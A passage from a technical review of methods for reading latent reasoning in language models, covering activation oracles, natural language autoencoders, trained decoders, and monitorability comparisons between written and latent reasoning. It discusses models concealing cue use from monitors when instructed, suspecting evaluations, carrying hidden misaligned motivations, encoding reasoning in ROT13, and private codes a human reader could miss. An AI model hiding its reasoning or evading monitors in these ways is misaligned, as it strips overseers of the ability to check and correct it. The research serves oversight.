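where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would explain none of the variance, and a perfect one would explain all of it. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the loss was 0.15, the variance explained would be 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the target, which has never received an activation as an input token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage, the variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

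Reinforcement learning follows, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original wording. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To test whether a description has anything to do with the target's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the real activation:

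Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the strength α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description changed nothing in Opus 4.6, but the same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

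An edit that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, more so than adding a random vector did. The edit contained no number for the model to copy, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

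Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a staged investigation, an auditing model that could read the descriptions found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model 12% to 15% of the time without access to that model's training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

### Latent reasoners with their own translators

Oracles and autoencoders read models that developers built without a decoder in mind. A developer of a latent reasoner can instead train the reasoning and its translation together. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, do this with a single model. Their method, SELR, feeds the last hidden state back as Coconut does, and adds two losses:

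loss = answer loss + translation loss

The answer loss trains the model to give the right answer after the latent steps. For the translation loss, the model receives its own latent states with an instruction to write out the reasoning in them, and it is trained to bring that text closer to a reference solution. The model doesn't see the question while translating, so anything it writes that is specific to the problem must come from the states or be a guess.

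A version based on Llama 3.2 1B answered 42.5% of GSM8K questions correctly with six latent steps, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for written reasoning. A version that answers questions about images translated its states into text closer to the reference than the text from Heima, an earlier method that uses separate, much larger decoders.

To test whether the translations reflect the model's reasoning, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well each one agreed with the model's final answer. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and about 0.26 when it was wrong. They take this gap as evidence of faithfulness, but it is at least partly evidence against it. A translation that showed how the model reached a wrong answer would lead to that answer, so it would score as high as one that showed how the model reached a right answer. A low score suggests that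 the translation often shows something else, perhaps what a correct solution would look like, since that is what the model was trained to write.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DLR, a method for training a model to reason in new tokens instead of ordinary text. DLR turns written solutions into images, compresses the images into vectors and groups the vectors into 10,000 types. Each type becomes a token, and the model learns to write a handful of these tokens before its answer. An auxiliary decoder learns to turn the tokens back into text. While the decoder is being trained, its errors can't change the reasoning model, so the model doesn't adapt its reasoning to be easier to translate.

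The two published examples show which details the decoder recovers. For a problem about James's 60-metre sprints, the decoder described him running 180 miles and then 540 miles. In the other problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for 5 hours of overtime. The decoder produced the right sums, 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, but attributed the 400 to "Ethan" and referred to "extra comic pays".

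Chang and colleagues call such mistakes inconsequential, which is true for checking the arithmetic, since the decoder preserved the numbers and operations. But someone who wanted to know whose pay the model had calculated would get the wrong name. The decoder evidently filled gaps with details common in word problems, and a reader can't tell from the text which details it filled in.

A later stage of training does reward the model when a second language model can reach the right answer from the decoder's text. But the second model also receives the original problem, so it can ignore errors like "Ethan" and "miles", or even solve the problem without the text. The reward therefore does little to correct these errors.

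### Control tasks

Suppose a decoder receives one of Coconut's states from Carmen's puzzles and writes "The total is 70". Coconut may have computed the 70, but if the state contains only the numbers in the question, a capable decoder could write the same sentence by adding them itself.

Researchers met this problem with much simpler decoders. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes trained to read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's states. A high score could mean that the states contain the grammar, or that the probe learned it from the labelled examples. They therefore trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always get label 4 and "ran" label 9. The language model can't have worked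 out these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control, for a selectivity of 4 points, while another scores 96% and 70%, for a selectivity of 26. The first is slightly more accurate, but its score is much weaker evidence about the states, because it could have learned almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang found that several commonly used probes had low selectivity.

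A decoder that writes sentences has billions of parameters and is trained on a large body of human writing, so it can add far more information of its own than any probe can. Random labels are awkward to use with free text, but researchers can test whether a description's content comes from the state or the decoder in other ways, such as removing the state or choosing facts that only the target model could have learned.

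### What the input text already gives away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, began by taking the states away. Earlier work had tested verbalizers on facts such as the currency of the United States. The target reads a text that mentions the country, and the verbalizer has to name the currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations at all. These are the average shares of correct answers over six kinds of fact:

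| What answered | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the text only | 64% | 68% |
| Verbalizer trained to read activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbalizer | 38% | 27% |

The trained verbalizer did no better than a model without access to the activations. Its success on these questions therefore can't show that it extracts information that isn't in the input text.

Li and colleagues next trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. It got 82% right on currencies, against 79% for the trained verbalizer, and results were similar for most of the other facts. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. They found signs of this when they gave the verbalizer and the target model different knowledge. A verbalizer that knew things the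 target didn't tended to answer from what it knew.

They also introduced a stricter test with invented people. The target learns, for example, that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza, and then processes only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva". The verbalizer can't work out her favourite food by recovering that sentence, because it has never learned anything about her. In their experiments, verbalizers did barely better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues got better results with their own version of the test. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for a fully trained one, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can extract some information that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it. The targets themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, although they may not retrieve these facts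 when they read only a name.

The secret-word tests are stronger evidence because the oracle cannot get the word from the text or from its general knowledge. There are 20 possible words, so without activations it could guess correctly at most 5% of the time on average.

A description can also be useful when it contains only information that is already in the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations from four to eight places in that text. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. Given only the text, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so the text contained information that Qwen had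 not used.

The clues were therefore already in the text, and whether the description is easier to use depends on who reads it. The verbalizer, after its extra training, may draw some of these conclusions itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation.

### Invented details

Autoencoders' descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target has read. In the rhyme experiment, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle the passage didn't mention.

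To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. They tried two further checks that don't require the original text:

| Check | What they did | Result |
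|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removed a claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became | Removing true claims did more damage on average, but the pattern was too noisy to settle individual cases |
| Repetition | Looked for the same claim in descriptions of the previous tokens | Claims that recurred were more likely to be true |

The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. In one case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian because it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies, which supported the explanation.

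A decoder can still produce wrong names after training because they help the reconstructor. If the activation reflects a passage about a Korean dynasty, naming any king of that dynasty moves the reconstruction in roughly the right direction, even if the passage doesn't mention him. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation, and so reconstruct it well, while still describing it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges each claim separately instead of treating a good reconstruction as a sign that the whole description is faithful.

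Bazzani and Mossing's results fit this objection. They tracked twelve autoencoders during training on eight-billion-parameter Qwen models. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period. They also became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing anything down. A developer who tracked only variance explained, the measure of reconstruction, would have missed this decline.

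Bazzani and Mossing tried to correct the training itself. For the last 50 rounds, they added a reward for claims that a judge model could verify and a penalty for claims it could refute. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors by becoming vague and full of hedges.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces Flow-NLA, which models the whole range of activations that a description allows instead of a single best guess. With a single guess, two descriptions can earn the same reward even though they fit different sets of activations. For example, if activations had only one coordinate, one description might fit the values −1 and 1 equally well, while another fit 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise.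 The best guess for both is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the ordinary loss is the same for both. In three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in useful information while slowing the growth of invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so how it changes may depend on the model or on how researchers count false claims.

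All these checks test claims about the text, but investigators are usually more interested in claims about the model, which they can't compare with an original. For example, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often suggested that it suspected a test when its written reasoning didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe the suspicion itself, so they changed things that ought to affect it. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on real tests than in ordinary use, more often after they pushed the model's internal states towards the idea of a test, and generally less often after they made the test prompts more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but it doesn't show that any single description is true.

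### The description has its own reader

A description is also a trace, and its first reader is the reconstructor. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions the reconstructor can use, so the two models could develop wording that the reconstructor can use but that means something else, or nothing, to a person. In the terms used earlier for hidden codes, the reconstructor would be the Receiver and the person would be the Sentinel.

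In early experiments that did not start from readable summaries, some runs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The reconstructor was recovering more from the descriptions even as they became illegible to people. Starting from readable summaries prevented the garbling in later runs, though the researchers expect it to return with enough further training.

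To look for subtler codes, they changed the finished descriptions in ways that should leave their meaning alone and measured how much the reconstruction suffered:

| Change to the description | Loss of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing it | Small |
| Shuffling its points | Small |
| Translating it into French | Small |
| Rewriting it to be coherent | Substantial |
| Summarising it in two or three sentences | Substantial |

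The first three losses also didn't grow during training, so the reconstructor evidently doesn't depend much on the exact words or their order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count the last two as signs of a code, because both changes remove information. The summary clearly does, and the coherent rewrite removes contradictory claims that a person would want gone but that the reconstructor was using. The writing also got steadily worse over training.

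Paraphrase and translation tests can detect only codes that depend on wording. If the verbalizer used the name of a particular king to signal "formal chronicle, middle of a sentence", the name would remain after the text was translated into French or reordered. The reconstructor would decode the signal correctly, but a human reader would form a false belief about the passage. Passing these tests is good evidence against a cipher, but it does not rule out this kind of private convention.

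### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

An oracle's training also shapes what it leaves out. One might expect an oracle to read a model best after training on activations from that very model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. In the clearest case, where the models gave hints and had trained on nothing but the word game, the oracles named the hidden word this often:

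| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The third oracle hadn't become a poor reader in general. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

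The word still reached the oracle, since a probe on the oracle's late layers could identify it far more often than chance. The failure therefore occurred between those layers and the output. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered more than when they removed the changes to any other group of layers.

The oracle may have learned to ignore traces of the hidden word because they were present throughout its training but almost never helped it answer a question. If so, an oracle could also learn to ignore anything else that is constantly present in a model, such as a persistent goal. The evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller when the models had learned to refuse questions about the hidden word. Still, a developer who retrains an oracle for each new model has reason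 to keep an older one for comparison.

### How far to trust an answer

Karvonen and colleagues noted that oracles give an answer whether or not they have found anything. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) examines whether a reader can tell the good answers from the bad ones. It tests four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method of measuring confidence. A measure is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

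The simplest method was to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another was to give it the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

| Oracle | Right in free text | Right from the list | Stated number | Probabilities from the list |
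|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 96% |

The confidence scores that the oracles stated were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong.

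Every oracle was more accurate with the list, although the activations were the same. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and instead gave "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word ranked first when the oracle was limited to the list. The oracle had extracted the information but hadn't expressed it, so a poor description can lead readers to underestimate both what the state contains and what the decoder can extract. Accuracy also depended on the layer. On Qwen3.6-27B, it was 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way up the target model and only 6% with activations from halfway.

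An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of possible answers to offer, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question 20 times and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. This was the most reliable method for free text, and labelled answers for five secret words were enough to tune it. Without labels, the confidence is more useful for deciding which answers to check first than as a probability that an answer is right.

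## Comparing the legibility of text and latent reasoning

People who say that text is more legible than latent states are usually comparing two readers with unequal help. One reads sentences with the tokenizer's table and years of schooling, while the other looks at lists of numbers with no help at all. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), on detecting misaligned reasoning in models like Coconut, draws this contrast when it describes continuous thoughts as having "no inherent textual interpretation" and therefore leaving no trace that a person can read. With a lens, the second reader can read 30, 40 and 70 from Coconut's states for Carmen's puzzles, and text is then more legible only where the lens misses something.

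The choice of reader can also affect comparisons between latent models. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tests whether a model's latent states contain all the intermediate results of a reference solution in the right order. The paper's own model passed on about half of the questions, more than any other model. But a trained decoder wrote out that model's reasoning in full, while the other models were judged only on the top-scoring token from each latent state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a more lenient search and found complete solutions in the latent states for most of Coconut's and CODI's correct answers. Some of the new model's lead may therefore be due to its decoder.

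### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, the models would differ only in how they reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe came close with their models that could reason either way. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning on arithmetic by 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points, depending on the model, so a comparison should report accuracy as well as legibility. The rest of the procedure concerns the readers:

1. Ask the same questions about both kinds of trace, and choose them before seeing any results.
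2. Give both readers the same time and computing budget for each trace.
3. Count the cost of training the decoder, and of retraining it when the model changes.
4. As a control, give the decoder a state from an unrelated problem.
5. Find the correct answers by intervening on the model, since its trace may be misleading.

In a hypothetical example, a reader has to judge whether a model relied on a hint in its prompt. The model did so in half of the cases, and a reader who sees only the problem and the answer can do no better than chance.

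| What the reader also gets | Correct judgments (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The written trace | 80% |
| A decoder's description of the latent states | 74% |
| A decoder's description of states from an unrelated problem | 62% |

The right states account for only 12 of the 24 points that the reader gains from decoded states. The reader gains the other 12 even when the decoder receives the wrong states, perhaps because the decoder also sees the problem and can tell that it is too hard for the model to solve without help. The written trace needs the same control. If a trace from an unrelated problem leaves the reader at 50%, then all 30 points that the reader gains from the right trace come from its content.

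By this measure, text is ahead by 18 points, although the scores of 80% and 74% differ by only 6. A developer who only wants correct judgments would lose 6 points by switching to latent reasoning. The 18-point difference is also useful because 12 points of the decoder's help don't depend on the latent states, so a similar assistant might also help someone reading text.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 separate cases in each condition, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 13 points, so the state might add nothing. With 400 cases, the margin falls to about 6 points. The wrong state can also mislead a decoder and make the control score too low, so a second control with no state is worth running.

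Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* describes an experiment in which controls completely changed the interpretation of a probing result. The experiment used a tiny looped model and a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Linear probes on the model's states scored a perfect 1.0 at every loop depth, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and on the input embedding alone. A single yes-or-no feature, whether the input contained the leak, scored 0.99. The perfect score therefore gave no evidence that the loop had added anything.

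### Counting the decoder's cost

A decoder costs money before anyone reads a trace with it. Spread over the traces it reads, the cost is

cost per trace = cost of reading + (cost of training and testing) / (traces read before retraining)

Suppose training and testing a decoder costs $20,000, which is also an invented figure. This adds 2 cents to the cost of reading each trace if the developer reads a million traces before changing the model, and $2 if the developer reads only 10,000.

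People have already done the equivalent work for text by learning the language. But text can take more work to read. A written trace may run to thousands of tokens, while the Coconut and CODI models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied used six latent steps. If the decoder needs little compute and there are many traces to read, latent reasoning could take less work overall.

### Checking by intervention

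One way to check a decoded step is to change a number in the question and see whether the step and the final answer both change to match. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* does this with pairs of questions that differ by an edit that changes an intermediate result. The decoded reasoning usually contained the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the rival models. This is better evidence than finding the expected numbers in a single run, though the difference in decoders also affects the comparison between models.

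Models may also become less responsive to such changes as their reasoning moves into latent states. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed small GPT-2 models through training and found that they lost responsiveness when their reasoning became fully latent. A developer who checked a decoder before that point couldn't assume the results still held afterwards.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, is more optimistic about reading states directly. Ouro's training rewards good next-token predictions after every pass, so the paper calls the words read from each state "a faithful snapshot" of what the model represents. It also says that its authors could not manipulate the latent reasoning to test this. Researchers have since replaced CODI's latent vectors and cut off Huginn's access to the question, so intervention is possible in at least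 some latent models. Without an intervention, the words show what the model would say from a state at that point, but the model may use the state for something else.

### One base model, several ways of reasoning

The most direct comparison so far is *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026), which tested four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered directly, one wrote its reasoning first, and two reasoned in latent states. The latent versions used CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant that trains an extra decoder to reconstruct one written step from each latent state.

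Each prompt contained a user's guess at the answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had relied on it. Ferreira and colleagues ran every question with and without the guess, and counted the model as relying on it only if adding the guess changed the model's answer to match. They used only correct guesses because models rarely produce a particular wrong answer on their own, so a monitor could have detected reliance on a wrong guess from the answer alone. The original models relied on guesses to very different degrees, so the researchers first trained all of them to use such guesses.

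The scores below are how often a monitor ranked a case of reliance above a case without it, where 50% is chance. Each is an approximate average over many stages of that training, for grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) or commonsense questions (ECQA). The text and lens columns give scores for language models fine-tuned as monitors. The probe read the monitored model's internal activations as it wrote the answer.

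| Version of the model | Maths: model's own text | Maths: lens output | Maths: probe | Commonsense: model's own text | Commonsense: lens output | Commonsense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 87% | – | 91% | 71% | – | 94% |
| Written reasoning | 92% | – | 91% | 68% | – | 81% |
| CODI | 81% | 89% | 90% | 78% | 77% | 91% |
| SIM-CoT | 81% | 89% | 90% | 79% | 77% | 78% |

The latent models' "own text" is only their answer. On mathematics, the lens raised their scores by about 8 points and nearly closed the gap with written reasoning. The monitor that saw only the answers had also been fine-tuned for the task, so the gain probably comes from the latent states rather than the fine-tuning.

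Written reasoning helped the monitor on mathematics because it often contradicted the model's answer. When the model had relied on the user's suggested answer, its final answer disagreed with the last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, the model could write plausible support for any suggested answer, and the rates were 26% and 7%. When Ferreira and colleagues took the cases where the model had relied on the suggestion and replaced the reasoning with text from random examples, the monitor's score rose from 68% to 82% because the mismatch was easy to spot.

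On commonsense questions, SIM-CoT's own decoder described every latent state with the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People". Training a model with a decoder therefore doesn't ensure that the decoder will produce useful descriptions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. The table fits that conclusion, but the probe reads the activations at the answer rather than the latent reasoning. Every version has those activations, including the one that doesn't reason. The probe's success therefore shows that a developer can detect this behaviour without a readable trace, but not that latent reasoning is legible.

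The monitors' training also makes the formats look more equal than they are. A Qwen model prompted without fine-tuning or labelled examples scored about 88% from the written mathematics, nearly the same as the lens-based monitors scored after fine-tuning on labelled examples. On a new set of commonsense questions, the trained monitors for latent models lost 14 to 25 points, while those for written reasoning lost 4 or 5. Both lost much less on new mathematics problems.

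These results come from one small model with a habit the researchers had trained into it. Earlier studies also found that latent steps add little on question-answering tasks, so the commonsense results may be weak evidence about latent states that a model needs to answer correctly.

### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares two much larger models that share a base architecture. Gemma 4 writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, then starts another block if it needs more space.

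Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on the current tokens and one vector per position. Each vector is a weighted mixture of vocabulary embeddings, much like those in SoftThinking. DiffusionGemma therefore reasons partly in text and partly in latent states.

Engels and colleagues measure opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through something people can interpret. These are their upper bounds:

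| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

DiffusionGemma's two rows describe the same computation, and their depths differ only because one row assumes that someone can read the vectors and the other doesn't. The larger depth also assumes 48 revisions. The model usually needs 12 to 16, so the typical depth would be about a third as large.

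To test the assumption, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the leftover probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not drop. But the vectors still contained the exact probabilities of the kept tokens, so they carried somewhat more information than a list of words.

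The researchers then examined the remaining tokens in replies to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a word in the final text at the same position or up to ten positions away. A token counted as resembling a word if it was among the word's 50 closest neighbours in the embedding table. This standard is generous, since around a thousand different tokens could qualify at any one position. Comparing the result with the rate for random tokens would show how much of the 85% could be due to chance.

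Engels and colleagues also ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through OpenAI's monitorability evaluations and found that monitors did about equally well with the two. The monitors read only the finished text, so this test doesn't show whether they could have read the vectors. The test also used long answers that spanned many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, just as Gemma 4 writes its tokens in order. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that DiffusionGemma might be harder to monitor within a single block.

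In one example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence, writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who saw the revisions could follow the calculation, but the 3 is missing from the final text. Giving a monitor every revision would make its prompts much longer and more expensive.

Reasoning can be hard to read even when its individual tokens are readable. In another example, DiffusionGemma briefly represented two versions of a sentence, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, with the words shifted by one position between them. A reader who saw only the likely tokens at each position would have to work out which ones belonged together.

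### Text that needs a decoder

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, studied the reverse case, in which a model's text is unreadable but its internal states are close to English. They took a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1, converted its reasoning on about 85,500 prompts into ROT13, and fine-tuned the model on the result. It learned to reason in ROT13 and answer in English.

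The model was tested on 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died, without naming the person. For a question about the first American woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly.

Fang and Marks then tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher. They applied the logit lens to the states at each position and found that, in later layers, the top token was often the English word that the model was spelling out in ROT13. They collected these tokens, dropped repetitions, and had a small Llama model turn the list into ordinary prose. A larger Llama model compared the prose with the true reasoning and scored the match from 0 to 10. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the study, lists the scores:

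| What the grader compared with the true reasoning | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Raw ROT13 text | 3.27 |
| Reconstruction from layer 40 | 5.69 |
| Reconstruction from layer 58 | 7.73 |
| Reconstruction from the average of layers 54 to 62 | 7.84 |
| Reconstruction from layer 58, confident tokens only | 8.51 |

The best method scored about 5 points higher than the raw text, which scored 3.27. Fang and Marks also had the grader compare the reasoning for randomly paired questions. This control is important because all 50 questions follow nearly the same template, so even unrelated solutions would have a lot in common.

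The prose contained errors that the score does not reflect. For a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the model's reasoning named Hillary Clinton, but the lens output also contained the fragment "Cond" several times. The small Llama model expanded this to Condoleezza Rice and added that she served under George W. Bush, then switched to Clinton halfway through. In the Sally Ride example, the Llama model added her year of birth, which was in neither the reasoning nor the lens output, and concluded that she was born in Sacramento, although the original model had said only that she was born in California.

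"Cond" might mean that the model briefly considered Rice without writing her name, or it might be noise from the lens. Because the model also wrote a trace, an investigator can decode the ROT13 and see that the trace names only Clinton. A purely latent model would have no such text. A developer can read both the words and the internal states of a text-reasoning model, so a fair comparison should let the reader of text use both. Outsiders may have access only to the words.

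ROT13 is an easy case, and the training method made it easier. Fine-tuning made small changes to a model that already reasoned in English, which may be why its later layers still produced English words. Fang and Marks warn that a code developed through reinforcement learning could be more complex and further from English.

Some models could write readable text while reasoning elsewhere. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* notes that some looped designs let early passes at one position read the stored results of later passes at previous positions. Long reasoning could then run through this shared memory instead of the written tokens, which would be filler from which a person could learn nothing about the reasoning.

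### More computation between the words

Looped models also let researchers vary the amount of latent computation while keeping the reasoning trace in text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran two Ouro models with 4, 6 and 8 passes per token. A monitor read the text and judged whether the model had used a suggested answer or another cue in its prompt.

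The score adjusts for correct answers that the model would have reached without the cue. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right with the cue and 40% without it. At least half of its correct answers with the cue must be due to the cue. If the monitor flags 30% of those correct answers, the score is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%. Scores can't go above 100%.

When the prompt instructed the smaller model to hide its use of the cue, three of the eight tasks showed a clear decline:

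| Task | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Changes in accuracy or trace length did not explain the decline. In one logic puzzle, the trace referred to the suggested answer 22 times with four passes, 6 times with six passes and never with eight.

In this experiment, the extra passes changed what the model wrote, and a better reader can't recover a reference to the cue that isn't in the text. The decline might also be partly because the model got better at following the instruction to hide the cue. Ouro normally uses four passes, so the results for eight may not apply to a model trained to use that many.

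Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the models were told to hide the cue, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.75%, while the others ranged from 66.22% to 79.25%. This is weak evidence because the models differ in much more than looping, but it doesn't suggest that looping itself makes text less useful to a monitor.

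### Whether decoders can make up the difference

Engels and colleagues think translators such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are the way to keep future latent models transparent if simpler methods stop working. Dilgren and Wiegreffe similarly conclude that current latent models are more interpretable than people had assumed. On this view, latent reasoning could be acceptable if a decoder gives monitors the information they need, even if nobody can read the raw states.

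Supporters can also point out that text needs validation. A written trace is easy to read, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A latent state is at least part of the computation, although the model may not depend on it. Latent states therefore leave less doubt than text about whether the trace matches the computation, but more about whether a description of the trace is accurate.

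Zhao and colleagues argue that the second kind of doubt is smaller if the reasoning model translates its own states, because a separate decoder creates a gap between the model that reasons and the model that explains. But using the same weights for both doesn't guarantee that the translation matches what the model computed. Their model's translations agreed poorly with its answers when the answers were wrong, which is when an accurate translation would be most useful.

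Sceptics object that having to build a decoder is already a loss. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds this objection into its version of the measure, which doesn't count a latent model as reasoning in natural language merely because someone has encoded its activations as words. Text that ordinary training has made illegible still counts as natural language. Because the definition depends on where the words came from, it can't replace a test with readers, but it does prevent a developer from making a latent model look transparent by adding a translation layer.

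The sceptics' case is strongest for problems that nobody has anticipated. Ferreira and colleagues could train their monitors because they had decided to look for reliance on hints and could create examples with known answers. Fang and Marks could score their reconstructions because they knew the cipher. Nobody has known answers to train or score against when a plan is unexpected. A person or monitor model reading English might still notice the plan, but a probe can detect only what its labels cover. A decoder that writes sentences might mention the plan, but readers would have to judge whether the decoder had invented it.

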